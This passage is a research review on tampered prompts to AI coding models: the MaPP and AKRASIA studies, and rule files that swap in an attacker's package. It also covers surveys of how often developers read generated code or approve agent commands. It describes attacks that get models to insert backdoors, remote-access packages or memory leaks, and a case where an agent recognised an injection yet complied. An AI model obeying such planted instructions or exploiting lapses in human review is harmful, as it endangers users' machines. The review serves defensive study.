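The ranking can favour the attacker. If the addition goes into the system prompt, for example through a poisoned prompt optimiser, then ρ(a) > ρ(q), and a model that respected the hierarchy would follow the addition over the user's request where the two conflict. A router can do this deliberately, because it handles the request before the chat template runs and can choose which message to put its text in.

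Better tracking of roles does not solve the problem of tampered requests. Edelman and colleagues built a detector that compares the label on each passage with the role that the model's internal activity suggests. It raises an alarm when the two disagree, as when a tool's output registers internally as a user's message. In their tests, it caught role forgeries with few false alarms. But it would miss a tampered request, because the label and the internal activity both indicate the user.

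Heibel and Lowd made part of this point in 2024. They welcomed instruction ranking as a way to reduce indirect prompt injection but doubted that it would be enough. They also wanted users to be able to audit the whole prompt for unwanted changes. A model on its own can judge an instruction only by its content. It can notice that an instruction is strange for the task, then refuse it or mention it. Some models sometimes do this, as the experiments with rule files below show.

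### The MaPP experiments of 2024

Heibel and Lowd published the first systematic measurements in July 2024, calling the attack MaPP, for "malicious programming prompt". Their attacker could add fewer than 500 bytes, or roughly 80 words, to a programming prompt. They tested the attack on HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python exercises, each with the first line of a function, a description of what it should do and tests to check the result. They placed the attacker's text in the user's message, just before the exercise.

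They tried three insertions that suit almost any program:

- fixing the starting value of the random-number generator
- printing details of the system, which could expose them to anyone who sees the output
- adding a list that doubles in size each time the function runs, until the computer runs out of memory

Each model did all 164 exercises ten times under each of the three insertions and ten times without any, producing 6,560 programs.

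Of the seven models in the main text, five (Llama 3 70B, the three Claude 3 models and GPT-4o) included each flaw more than 95% of the time. Two Gemini 1.5 models in the paper's appendix also exceeded 95%. The exceptions were Llama 3 8B, which printed the system details 85% of the time, and GPT-3.5, which produced a functioning memory leak 64% of the time. GPT-3.5 seems to have lacked the skill, as it often wrote half of the leak without creating the list.

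These percentages include programs that failed their tests. With F and B as before, the probability that a program works and also contains the flaw satisfies

P(F and B) ≥ P(F) + P(B) − 1.

For GPT-4o with the fixed starting value, P(F) was 88.3% and P(B) was 98.6%, so at least 86.9% of its programs worked and contained the flaw. GPT-4o passed 87.9% of the exercises without any insertion, so this attack barely changed its pass rate. But the memory leak reduced GPT-4o's pass rate to 80.9% and Claude 3 Opus's from 83.9% to 70.7%.

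A separate test covered weaknesses that arise only in particular programs, such as a database query that an outsider can manipulate. Heibel and Lowd took 16 scenarios from earlier research, wrote an insertion for each and ran each scenario once with it and once without. With the insertions, every model produced the intended weakness in at least 75% of the scenarios, and GPT-4o did so in all 16. Without them, the models produced only a few. With only 16 runs per model using the insertions, even GPT-4o's perfect score is compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true rate of about 79%. Nobody checked whether the programs in this test worked.

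The experiments left little doubt that the models of 2024 would follow a short, plain addition to a prompt. But the test conditions favored the attacker, because the whole prompt was short and the insertion made up a large part of it. Heibel and Lowd acknowledge that real prompts are more crowded. A coding agent may send thousands of words of standing instructions with each request.

### AKRASIA and the models of 2026

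Chua and colleagues tested newer models in September 2026. Their attacker, a prompt-improvement service or an interceptor, can read the request and knows which model will receive it, but knows nothing about the model's weights or training data. The attack therefore also works against models available only through a provider.

In the version with a service, the altered prompt goes back to the victim, who could read it before sending it to the model. Its two worked examples and extra rules would look odd to anyone who read it. An interceptor, or a service that forwards prompts directly, would not face that risk.

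The programming test used 175 problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems, and tried four harmful additions to the code. The first slowed the program with a pointless loop, and the second filled up memory. The third sent the computer's network address to a server, and the fourth installed a package that gave the attacker remote access. These last two were closer to what a real attacker might want. The table shows averages over the four additions and several kinds of marker. "Success" is the share of programs with the behaviour the attacker wanted, and "accuracy" is the share that solved the problem.

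| Model | Success with the marker | Success without the marker | Accuracy with the marker | Accuracy without the marker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 90.4% | 5.2% | 93.0% | 92.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 89.7% | 20.6% | 88.0% | 86.0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 80.3% | 11.3% | 75.0% | 76.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 61.7% | 7.3% | 85.2% | 95.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 55.2% | 34.5% | 80.8% | 94.6% |

By the same inequality, at least 83% of Gemini 3.5 Flash's programs both solved the problem and did what the attacker wanted. For GPT-5.5, the figure is between 36% and 55%. Most of GPT-5.5's loss of accuracy came from the slow-down and the memory filler, possibly because contest problems limit time and memory.

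#### What the averages hide

The averages for Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 combine very different results. Neither model sent the network address when the marker was present, but Claude Sonnet 5 installed the attacker's package 92% of the time and GPT-5.5 did so 73% of the time. Of the four additions, the package gives an attacker the most power, and on Claude Sonnet 5 it also worked best. The difference between the package and the network address fits the point about ordinary instructions, because programs routinely install packages, while a solution to a contest problem has no reason to contact a server.

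The zeros may not all be refusals. Chua and colleagues counted a success only when their server received the address, so a program that tried and failed to connect would also count as a failure. Oddly, Claude Sonnet 5 did send the address in about 4% of the runs without the marker. A technical fault in that part of the test is possible, and it would mean that the two lowest averages in the table are too low.

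#### GPT-5.5's "clean" rate of 34.5%

The runs that Chua and colleagues call "clean" still used the altered prompt, with its examples and its rule, and left out only the marker. The 34.5% is therefore how often GPT-5.5 wrote such code under the altered prompt even though the condition for it was not met. It does not measure how often the model writes such code for an ordinary user.

The marker raised GPT-5.5's success rate by only 20.7 percentage points, from 34.5% to 55.2%, compared with about 85 points for Gemini 3.5 Flash. The GPT-5.5 result is therefore weak evidence of a conditional backdoor, but it is more useful as a measure of prompt tampering, because an intermediary who alters a request mostly wants the addition to take effect and would include the marker every time. GPT-5.5 complied with the complete altered prompt in 55% of cases.

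Another possible explanation is that the test misclassified normal code as an attack, since a legitimate solution may also contain a long loop or a large list. This would fit GPT-5.5's clean rates, which were 56% for the slow-down and 52% for the memory filler, but 21% for the package and zero for the network address. However, the clean rate for the slow-down ranged from 7% to 84% depending on the kind of marker the prompt described. Normal solutions to the same problems should not vary like that, so the altered prompt probably caused most of it. Runs with the user's original request would settle the question.

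#### The 99.34% figure and the automated defences

The study's headline success rate of 99.34% comes from multiple-choice questions, not from writing code. Gemini 3.5 Flash had to pick the correct completion of a program, and the attacker wanted it to pick a wrong one. Following an instruction to pick option B is much easier than writing a program that works and also does something else. The attack's average success rate against GPT-5.5 on these questions was 4%. The altered prompts can also include instructions to conceal the rule, and GPT-5.5 complied less often as the required deception increased, at 60%, 44% and 4% for the three versions.

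Chua and colleagues tested three automated defences on six models, again only on the multiple-choice questions. Chain-of-Scrutiny checks whether the model's reasoning is consistent with its answer. ONION looks for words that don't fit their surroundings. PeerGuard has models check one another's reasoning for logical gaps. The attack still succeeded more than half the time in 14 of the 18 combinations of defence and model.

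Even this overstates how well the defences worked, because three of the four exceptions involved GPT-5.5, which had resisted the attack anyway. Only Chain-of-Scrutiny on Claude Sonnet 5 clearly worked, cutting the attack's success rate from 92% to 9%. In five combinations of model and defence, the attack succeeded more often with the defence than without it. For example, PeerGuard raised the attack's success rate on DeepSeek-V4-Pro from 89% to 98%.

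The defences might do even worse on generated programs. Chain-of-Scrutiny checks for a mismatch between the model's reasoning and its answer. A wrong answer to a multiple-choice question creates such a mismatch, but a program that solves the problem correctly and also installs a package might not.

### Rule files that swap one package for another

Coding agents read rule files, which hold standing instructions for a project, such as which style to follow and which tools to use. Many developers download ready-made rule files from public collections. *Package Hallucination Attacks on Coding Agents through Prompt Injection in Rule Files* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studies an attack in which someone publishes a rule file with one extra instruction, to use the attacker's package in place of a popular one. The attacker's package works like the original but also runs hidden code.

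This attacker knows less than an intermediary does. Wang and colleagues assume that the attacker never sees the user's request and doesn't know which agent or model the user has. But the agent loads the rule file with every task. In OpenHands, the open-source agent they used most, the file becomes part of the system prompt, so the extra instruction has higher priority than the user's request.

The researchers built harmless versions of ten such packages, which only printed a message, and put them on a private copy of the Python package index. They counted only tasks in which the agent used the genuine package when nobody interfered, which rules out cases where the unwanted behaviour would have occurred anyway. AKRASIA's published comparison lacks this check. On average across five open models, the generated code imported the attacker's package 79.3% of the time, and it also ran and triggered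 the hidden behaviour 67.7% of the time.

One plainly worded, handwritten instruction, which told the agent to ignore its earlier instructions, got the package imported only 15% of the time. To reach 79%, the researchers used an automated search that rewrote the instruction over many rounds. Plain instructions nearly always worked in the MaPP experiments, but the prompts were very different. In one OpenHands example, the injected instruction took up 139 of about 13,800 tokens, or 1%, and most of the rest was the agent's own policies and tool descriptions.

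An addition may also work better the closer it is to the task. Del Orbe, Hastings and Vaidyan (2026), in *Context-Based Adversarial Attacks on AI Code Generators*, tested models from 2024 and earlier and found that insecure hints succeeded 62% of the time when placed just before the code to be written, and 23% of the time when at least 300 tokens away. An intermediary sees the request and can put the addition right next to it, so the 15% probably underestimates how often a plain addition could succeed from that position.

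Wang and colleagues tuned their instruction on one small open model, but it also worked on models they had not used for tuning. In OpenHands with GPT-5.5, the attacker's package got into the code in 39% to 98% of tasks, depending on which package it replaced. The range was 69% to 98% with Cursor and 31% to 59% with Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4.6. All the agents ran without asking for permission. NumPy, the most popular of the packages, was usually the hardest to replace, perhaps because models have seen so many correct examples of its use.

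#### How Claude Code responded

Wang and colleagues also read Claude Code's full record on 87 tasks that needed NumPy. The attack succeeded in 27 of them. In 22 of these, Claude Code cited the injected instruction as a project requirement, and in two it complied without comment. In the other three, it identified the instruction as an attack in its reasoning but complied anyway, treating the rule file as authoritative.

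In 16 of the 60 failed attacks, Claude Code refused because the instruction looked suspicious, and in 11 it used NumPy without mentioning the instruction. In the other 33, it first wrote the attacker's package into the program and switched back only when the program crashed because the package was not installed. Including the 27 successful attacks, Claude Code initially complied in 60 of 87 tasks, or 69%. If the package had already been installed, the attack might have succeeded about twice as often.

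Larger projects were harder to attack. On 43 tasks that required changes across several files of an existing project, the attacker's package ended up in the code only 18.6% of the time. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the amount of surrounding code, which makes the instruction a smaller share of the prompt. The agent would also have seen from the existing files which package the project already used.

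Automatic detectors did not reliably distinguish altered rule files from normal ones. The researchers tested five detectors on 100 files of each kind. One missed every altered file, and the one with the lowest miss rate, 20%, also flagged 34% of the normal files. Every rule file consists of instructions to an AI system, so a detector that searches for such instructions will find them in harmless files too.

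*Trust Me, Import This* (2026) describes how attackers can also steer the choice of package through malicious skills, which are shared sets of instructions that extend what an agent can do. The installation step offers little protection because agents install packages without inspecting their contents, as *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (2026) points out.

### Do more capable models comply more often?

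Heibel and Lowd concluded that a model that follows instructions well may also follow an attacker's instructions well, because the models that were best at programming in their tests also added flaws most reliably. They warned that making models larger would not solve the problem. Wang and colleagues found the same pattern across 12 models in one agent. The small Qwen2.5-Coder-7B adopted the attacker's package in 23% to 50% of tasks, and the much larger DeepSeek-V4-Flash did so in 95% to 100%.

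Del Orbe and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which had been trained with human feedback to follow instructions, wrote no vulnerable code in response to neutral prompts. Given direct insecure instructions, GPT-3.5 complied every time and GPT-4 80% of the time, while two open models complied only 20% of the time. They suggest that training to follow instructions may have caused the difference, but they did not isolate its effect, and the four models also differed in size and age.

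Munir and colleagues made a cleaner comparison, because their ten models included three pairs in which only one member had received instruction training. The trained member produced slightly less vulnerable code in every pair, by at most 8 percentage points. They found no clear link between model size and vulnerability either, but all their models were small, at 3 to 13 billion parameters.

In Chua and colleagues' tests, better models did not consistently comply more. GPT-5.5 was the most resistant of their five models on programming tasks, while Qwen3.6-35B, the weakest of the five at programming, complied 80% of the time. On the multiple-choice questions, they also ran one version of the attack against a GPT-4 model from 2023, which gave the attacker's answer 47% to 98% of the time, depending on the marker. GPT-5.5 gave it 2% to 6% of the time.

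These findings may be compatible. A model needs some skill to carry out an addition, which would explain why weak models sometimes fail and why compliance first rises with ability. Among models that have the skill, compliance probably depends more on whether developers trained them to recognise suspicious instructions. That training seems to help most when the addition looks like an attack. GPT-5.5 resisted AKRASIA's elaborate multiple-choice prompts almost completely, yet it installed an unknown package in most of the programs it wrote.

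### Models that these studies did not test

The newest model in the AKRASIA experiments, Claude Sonnet 5, came out on 30 June 2026. Wang and colleagues published in October, but the leading models they tested were GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Edelman and colleagues, who also published in October, tested Claude Opus 5 but gave it no programming tasks. None of these studies covers Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4, so how often those models comply with altered coding requests is unknown.

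The improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-5.5 suggests that newer models will better resist conspicuous additions to a request. It is much weaker evidence that they will resist a short addition that reads like a normal requirement, because a model that refused those would also refuse many genuine users. Heibel and Lowd's experiment would be easy to repeat, but none of the later studies tried its short, plain insertions on a leading model released since 2024.

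## How often do people read generated code before running it?

Once a model has complied with an altered request, someone who reads the code before running it can still prevent the harm. No study has observed how often people do this in a representative sample. In surveys of developers, the share who say they read every line ranges from 25% to 75%. The 25% figure is for reading thoroughly before running the code, while the 75% figure is for reading at an unspecified time. The surveys differed in their questions and respondents, which probably explains most of the gap.

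### Before running, before committing and before merging

A developer usually runs new code on their own machine first to see whether it works. If it does, they commit it, which records the change in the project's history. On a shared project, they then submit a pull request, a proposal that a colleague may review before merging the change into the main version.

Reading the code before the first run is the only one of these checks that protects the developer's own machine. If a program installs a remote-access package, as in the AKRASIA experiments, a developer who runs it and then reads it before committing has read it too late. Later checks are more useful against planted weaknesses, but they don't help someone who wants a script to rename photos and will probably never commit it.

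Studies often blur these differences. In *How Do Software Professionals Evaluate AI-Generated Code?*, Määttä, Arif and colleagues (2026) note that researchers write variously of verifying, double-checking, assessing and inspecting code. They surveyed 163 software professionals in Finland between December 2025 and February 2026, using "validation" to mean anything people do to become more confident that the code matches their intent, which would include running it. They also asked when people validate code, and plan to report the answers separately.

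Running a program is a sensible way to find ordinary mistakes, but it is poorly suited to finding backdoors because a program with a successful backdoor still works and will pass a quick trial. If the backdoor acts immediately, it will do its damage during the trial.

### The survey of developers in Bangladesh

The most direct figures come from a Bangladeshi survey of 116 regular users of AI coding assistants, reported in *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (Latif, Raihan and colleagues, 2026). Of the respondents, 25.0% said they thoroughly read every line of generated code before running it, 44.8% said they read the code but expected to miss subtle errors, and 30.2% said they skimmed it or ran it immediately.

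The researchers recruited respondents through their professional networks and public Facebook groups, and encouraged them to forward the survey. About 77% were software engineers and 11% were students. Even if the sample had been random, the margin of error around the 25% figure would run from roughly 17% to 34%.

#### Experience makes a large difference

In each experience band up to seven years, only 10% to 13% of respondents read every line. The share was 50% among those with 8 to 15 years of programming experience and 53% among those with more. These percentages correspond to 8 of 72 respondents with less than eight years' experience and 21 of 41 with eight or more.

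The overall figure therefore depends heavily on who answers. If s is the share of respondents with at least eight years' experience, the share who read every line is about

0.11(1 − s) + 0.51s.

In this survey s was 0.36, which gives about 25%. A survey of senior developers alone could report twice that without anyone behaving differently.

#### What careful reading goes along with

Latif and colleagues also calculated rank correlations between careful reading and answers to other questions. These correlations range from −1 (the most careful readers score lowest on the other question) to 1 (they score highest).

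| Answer compared with careful reading | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Accepting code because it "looks right" | −0.68 |
| Inspecting an answer less when the AI presents it confidently | −0.62 |
| Having accepted code that later turned out to have a bug | −0.53 |
| Feeling less ownership of the code | −0.46 |
| Years of programming experience | 0.27 |

Careful reading correlated more strongly with the other answers than anything else in the survey did. This does not show that reading prevented the bugs, because each person answered all the questions in one sitting, and someone who sees themselves as careful may give the careful answer every time. The measured correlation with bugs could also be weaker than the true one, since people who hardly read their code may never discover some of the bugs they accepted.

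Reading every line did not keep out every bug. All but one of the 116 respondents had at some point accepted generated code that later turned out to have a subtle bug, so at least 28 of the 29 thorough readers had done so. Some of them may have become thorough because of such a bug.

The developers surveyed also reported how they validate code. The most common method was running it and checking the output (73.3%), followed by working through the logic mentally (66.4%). Only 26.7% used unit tests, which are small automatic tests of individual parts of a program, and 20.7% had a colleague review the code.

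### Sonar's survey and METR's developers

Sonar, a company that sells tools for checking code, surveyed a much larger group of more than 1,100 professional developers for its 2026 State of Code Developer Survey. Of these, 48% said they always verify AI-generated code before committing it, although 96% said they do not fully trust such code. Sonar benefits if developers seem to check too little, and its summary also reports that users of its product have fewer outages caused by AI-generated code.

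With a sample of this size, the sampling error is only about three percentage points either way. The meaning of the 48% is less clear, because someone could verify code with tests or an automatic scanner without reading it, and will usually have run it before the commit. The other 52% don't necessarily skip checking, since a developer who verifies 19 changes out of 20 belongs in that group.

The highest figure is from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems: 75% of the developers in its study said they read every line of AI-generated code. All the developers said they needed to modify the code. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) followed 16 developers through 246 real tasks between February and June 2025, allowing AI tools on a random half or so of the tasks.

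The 75% is 12 of 16 people, so the true rate among similar developers could be anywhere from about 48% to 93%. That range does not overlap with the one for Bangladesh, so chance probably does not explain the whole difference. METR's developers were also far from typical. They usually had more than a decade of experience and had worked for an average of five years on their projects, which had strict standards for new code.

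### What developers do when someone is watching

Surveys rely on people describing their own habits correctly, which METR's experiment gives some reason to doubt. Developers in the experiment estimated afterwards that AI had cut the time their tasks took by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. Someone who misjudges time can still know whether they read the code, but a conscientious developer would also want to say they had read every line.

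Becker and colleagues also labelled screen recordings in steps of about ten seconds. In 44 recordings of tasks with AI allowed, developers spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up the AI's output, or about 11 minutes of a two-hour task, the average length in the study. Whether 11 minutes is enough to read every line depends on how much code the AI produced, so the recordings neither confirm nor contradict the 75%.

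Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025), in *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, watched 13 developers use coding agents between August and October 2025. Each had at least three years' professional experience and spent 45 minutes working on their own task while thinking aloud. Nine developers, all working within their expertise, carefully reviewed every change the agent made. Three others were working outside their expertise and did not necessarily read the code, but they closely monitored the agent's decisions and the program's output. The last developer wrote his own code and used the agent to explain the existing program.

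Two of the developers who did not always read the code still rejected packages that the agent tried to install. Doing so could have stopped the package attacks that Chua and colleagues and Wang and colleagues tested, even if nobody read the program, but not a weakness written into the code itself.

These developers also typically gave their agents only one or two steps per prompt, which kept the amount of new code manageable. They knew that researchers were watching, and 12 of the 13 came from the researchers' own networks. Both facts probably raised the share who read the code carefully. Huang and colleagues recorded whether each developer reviewed the changes and how they tested the program, but not which they did first.

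Alongside their survey, Latif and colleagues watched 14 developers build a small web application with their usual tools, in sessions of 45 to 60 minutes. Three of the developers read every generated file before running anything. Two others didn't read the source code and judged the program almost entirely by its interface. Partway through, the researchers asked everyone to explain, fix or change part of the application, and neither of those two could find the relevant code.

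All three people who read all the code before running it had about two years' experience, although the survey found that few people with that much experience read code thoroughly. Fourteen people are too few to overturn the survey result, but habits clearly vary a good deal among people with the same level of experience.

Many more sessions are available online, and *Vibe coding* (2025) analyses videos from YouTube and Twitch. These videos are weak evidence of how often people normally read generated code, because people programming for an audience may explain code they would otherwise skip, or skip code that would bore viewers.

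### Students

*Exploring Student-AI Interactions in Vibe Coding* (2025) has the clearest recordings of less experienced people. Nineteen computing students at a North American university, nine from an introductory course and ten from an advanced one, each spent an hour building a budgeting application in Replit, a browser-based programming environment.

Students were trying out the application in 64% of the 1,830 actions the researchers labelled, and reading or editing code or error logs in 7%. Six of the 19 students never spent significant time reading code or logs: one of the ten advanced students and five of the nine introductory students. No student wrote a unit test.

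The 7% is a share of actions, so several minutes of reading count the same as one click. Replit also discouraged reading, because it displays a working preview of the application and doesn't show the code by default. The results could be quite different in an editor that opens each new file on the screen.

Beginners may not run the code at all. The paper cites an earlier study by Kazemitabaar and colleagues, in which students on an introductory course ran AI-generated code only 60% of the time. Code that a student doesn't run cannot harm the student's machine, though it might harm someone who runs it later.

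### People who cannot program

People with no programming background are the least likely to understand the code they run, and there is little research on how often they look at it. In *From Prompting to Verification* (2026), Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe surveyed 162 people who practise vibe coding. Vibe coding means describing a program in ordinary language, judging the result mainly by running it, and asking the AI for changes instead of editing the code. The researchers recruited 54 non-developers, 54 novices and 54 professionals in early 2026 through Prolific, a website that finds research participants.

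Respondents rated how often they checked AI-generated code before using it, from "never" to "always". About 45% of the professionals answered "always", and about 45% of the novices answered "often". Non-developers gave lower answers more often, and only they answered "never".

On another item, though, the typical respondent in each of the three groups disagreed that they run AI-generated code without checking it first, and the groups did not differ significantly. Taken literally, this would mean that most non-developers check code before they run it.

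Their other answers suggest that "checking" may not mean reading the code. The typical respondent in every group agreed that they usually run the code once to see if it works. The typical non-developer also agreed that they sometimes give up on debugging because they can't understand the AI's code, while the typical professional disagreed. A non-developer could honestly report checking a program after only looking at its output or glancing at code they didn't understand, and neither check would reveal a backdoor.

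When Fawzy and colleagues accounted for how much people used AI tools and how much they programmed without them, the difference between non-developers and professionals in how often they checked generated code was no longer statistically significant. Each step up the scale of weekly hours spent programming without AI still predicted 15% higher odds of more frequent checking, although the data are compatible with anything from 1% to 31%. Nearly half of the non-developers (46%) never programmed without AI.

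Two reviews of other people's accounts seem to disagree about how much people check generated code. *Vibe Coding in Practice* (2025), which draws on 101 sources such as blogs and forum posts, found that people, especially those without development experience, often skipped testing, trusted the code uncritically or left the checking to the AI. *Vibe Coding in Software Development* (2026), which drew on 172 sources for its account of how people work, found more checking than the original idea of vibe coding implies.

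Both could be right. The more recent review describes a loop in which the developer prompts the AI, runs the result, inspects it and prompts again, so even a careful inspection comes after the code has run.

### Review before merging

Pull requests leave a public record, so researchers can study code review without relying on people's memories. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, analysed leading open-source AI projects up to June 2026. The amount of code increased while human review comments per line fell, and the rate was far lower for code submitted by automated accounts.

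Comments are an imperfect measure of reading. A reviewer who reads every line and approves the code without comment leaves the same record as one who approves it unread. A fall in comments per line of code could mean that reviewers are reading less of each change, but it could also mean that AI-written code has fewer faults worth mentioning or that automatic reviewers find them first.

The fall is consistent with Bodkin and colleagues' interpretation that reviewers have more code than they can read. But it is weak evidence about the danger to the person who submitted the code, who will usually have run it before opening the pull request.

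### Why the figures range from a quarter to three quarters

The studies cover different groups of people and count different things. In the table, "before the first run" means before the code has run anywhere.

| Study | People and date | What they said or did | Result | Before the first run? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latif and colleagues, survey | 116 users of AI assistants in Bangladesh; published November 2026 | Said they thoroughly read every line before running it | 25% | Yes |
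| Latif and colleagues, sessions | 14 developers in Bangladesh; published November 2026 | Read every generated file before running anything | 3 developers named | Yes |
| Fawzy and colleagues | 54 professionals among 162 vibe coders; February 2026 | Said they always check code before use | About 45% | Unclear |
| Sonar | Over 1,100 professional developers; 2026 | Said they always verify code before committing | 48% | No |
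| Becker and colleagues | 16 experienced open-source developers; February to June 2025 | Said they read every line | 75% | Not stated |
| Huang and colleagues | 13 experienced developers; August to October 2025 | Carefully reviewed every change | 9 of 13 | Not recorded |
| *Exploring Student-AI Interactions in Vibe Coding* | 19 students; published July 2025 | Spent significant time reading code or logs at least once | 13 of 19 | Not recorded |
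| Bodkin and colleagues | Leading open-source AI projects; up to June 2026 | Wrote review comments on pull requests | Fewer per line | No |

#### Wording

Wording alone could explain much of the gap between 25% and 75%. Respondents in Bangladesh could answer that they read the code but expected to miss subtle errors, and 44.8% did. A METR developer who read every line but knew they would miss some mistakes might well have chosen that answer too. Adding the 44.8% to the 25.0% who read thoroughly gives 69.8% who read the code in some way, close to METR's 75%.

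The remaining 30.2% may be the more useful number for judging the risk from backdoors. These people skim the code or run it immediately, so they could miss even a fairly obvious addition. These figures don't show how much the other 70% would notice.

The two figures near the middle, 48% from Sonar and about 45% from Fawzy and colleagues, both count professionals who "always" check. They come from very different samples, and neither measures how many people read the code.

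#### Experience and stakes

METR's developers had a level of experience that was associated with thorough reading in Bangladesh, where about half of the developers with eight or more years of experience read every line. Other people would also review their code, which would carry their names in well-known projects.

Developers seem to read more carefully when more depends on the code. In interviews for *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), one developer described reading through generated code before running it, and several said that people review production code more strictly than internal or experimental code. Much AI-generated code is for lower-stakes uses. In Sonar's survey, 88% of developers used AI for prototypes and 83% for non-critical internal software. Formal review is also uncommon in research, where only 34% of the 506 programming researchers in *How Researchers Use and Verify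 AI Coding Assistants* (2026) regularly used it.

This is reasonable if the worry is a faulty product, but it does not protect the developer's machine. Malicious code can act as soon as it runs, and deleting the script an hour later does not undo the harm.

#### People and programs

A share of people is also different from a share of programs. Suppose person i runs n_i generated programs and reads a fraction r_i of them first. The share of programs that run unread is

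U = 1 − (Σ n_i r_i) / (Σ n_i).

Questions about what people "always" do estimate the share of people who read all their code (r_i = 1), which is weak evidence about U, the share of programs run unread. Suppose nine people each run one program a week and read it first, while a tenth runs 91 and reads none. Then 90% of the people always read their code, but 91% of the programs are run unread. Fawzy and colleagues found no sign that people who spend more hours vibe coding check less often. But hours are a poor measure of how many programs someone runs when an agent can write and run several in a few minutes.

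#### From suggestions to agents

The developers in METR's study, who used AI tools from early 2025, accepted fewer than 44% of the code generations from the editor Cursor. They decided on one proposed change at a time, which gave them a natural point to read it. Agents now produce much larger changes. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of agent users, 56% said they inspected the changes and 69% agreed that line-by-line review cannot keep up.

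The surveys cannot show whether reading has declined, because METR's 75% from 2025 and Latif and colleagues' 25% from 2026 come from different groups of people. Some developers report that their own habits have changed. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who wrote "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". Selsam works at a company that builds these tools, so his habits may have changed more than most developers' have.

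## How closely do people check the commands a coding agent wants to run?

A coding agent runs code and installs packages as it works, so reading the finished program comes too late to protect the user's machine. The last human check is the permission prompt, which seems weak. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 86% of 1,053 paid testers in an experiment approved a clearly dangerous command.

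### What a permission prompt shows

In manual mode, according to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code asks for permission before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network. Someone using it to rename photos might get one prompt before the agent writes the script and another before it runs it. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of research and products, found that agents preview the changes when they edit files, but most prompts for commands show only the raw command on a single line.

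A command such as "python rename_photos.py" names the script without showing what is in it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out that approving such a command authorises whatever code the script contains. To judge the command, the user needs to have read the script when the agent wrote it. Claude Code has a mode that lets the agent edit files in the working folder without asking, so the user sees only the command.

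A request to install a package shows the package's name, which might make the user suspicious. But if a program installs the package when it runs, as in the AKRASIA experiments, the user only has to approve running the program.

### How often people approve, and how often nobody asks them

Anthropic's announcement also reports that in ordinary use of Claude Code, users approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of the task plans Claude asked them to approve.

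Many commands run without a permission prompt. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission checks, and 62% of users had either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a standing rule that lets some shell commands run without approval, and that share was growing by roughly 5 percentage points every five weeks.

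Many of these rules are very broad. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any shell command, and another 43% allow any command that starts with the name of a script interpreter, such as Python or Node. Allowing any Python command is nearly as permissive as allowing everything, because a Python script can run shell commands. It is unclear from the announcement whether these are percentages of all users or only of those with rules. The share of all users who let any script run is nearly half in the first case and about a quarter (0.48 × 49.5%) in the second. Either way, many users would never see a permission prompt before a backdoored script runs.

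People who use other agents do the same. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, found that a sizable minority of Codex users inside OpenAI allowed every command beginning with "python". One person's settings let Codex start another copy of itself with all checks switched off. In Liu and colleagues' decoy experiment, 401 of 440 Codex sessions ran without approval.

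Experienced users rely on auto-approval more. The newsletter Resilient Cyber, summarising an Anthropic study of millions of interactions, reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval about 20% of the time, while those with around 750 sessions used it more than 40% of the time. The two groups may be different kinds of people, since someone who dislikes giving an agent that much freedom might stop using it well before session 750.

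Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* adds that experienced users interrupt the agent more often. Watching an agent and stopping it when it goes wrong is a reasonable way to supervise a long task, but it works less well against a malicious command, which can finish before anyone reacts.

#### From 93% to 97%

In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users approved 93% of permission prompts. The share they rejected fell from 7% to 3% in about five months, which could mean that people had become less careful.

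Other changes could have moved the approval rate in either direction. Newer models may have proposed fewer commands that users objected to, which would raise the rate even if users checked just as closely. But standing rules remove the prompts that people approve routinely, so wider use of these rules should have lowered the rate for the remaining prompts. Anthropic does not say whether it counted the same kinds of users and prompts both times. The increase is therefore not good evidence that users became more careless.

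### Why a high approval rate does not prove inattention

Most commands that an agent proposes are harmless, so a careful user would approve most of them too. Let h be the share of prompts that a user ought to refuse, c the share of those that the user does refuse, and f the share of harmless prompts that the user refuses by mistake or out of caution. The approval rate is then

A = 1 − hc − (1 − h)f.

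The approval rate A is only h higher for a user who catches no dangerous commands (c = 0) than for one who catches them all (c = 1), where h is the share of prompts that deserve refusal. If one prompt in 200 deserves refusal, the two users' approval rates differ by half a percentage point.

OpenAI's automated reviewer suggests that a reviewer can approve almost everything and still stop most of what it should. Codex does most of its work in a sandbox, and a separate model can review its requests to act outside the sandbox in place of the user. Trębacz and colleagues give an illustrative breakdown of 10,000 actions, in which 720 reached the reviewer and it refused 7. It therefore approved about 99% of the requests it saw, a higher share than Claude Code's users did. Yet it refused 90% of a set of artificial test cases in which the agent went beyond what the user wanted.

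The contrast with plans is better evidence, because it suggests that people do read what an agent shows them when it matters to their work. However, rejecting a plan in Claude Code means asking the agent to keep planning and telling it what to change. People may reject a safe plan because they prefer another approach. A command to run the tests gives them much less to disagree with. The 39% doesn't show that users would have refused more commands if they had read them more closely.

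To measure attention, someone has to know in advance which prompts a user should refuse.

### The experiment with 1,053 testers

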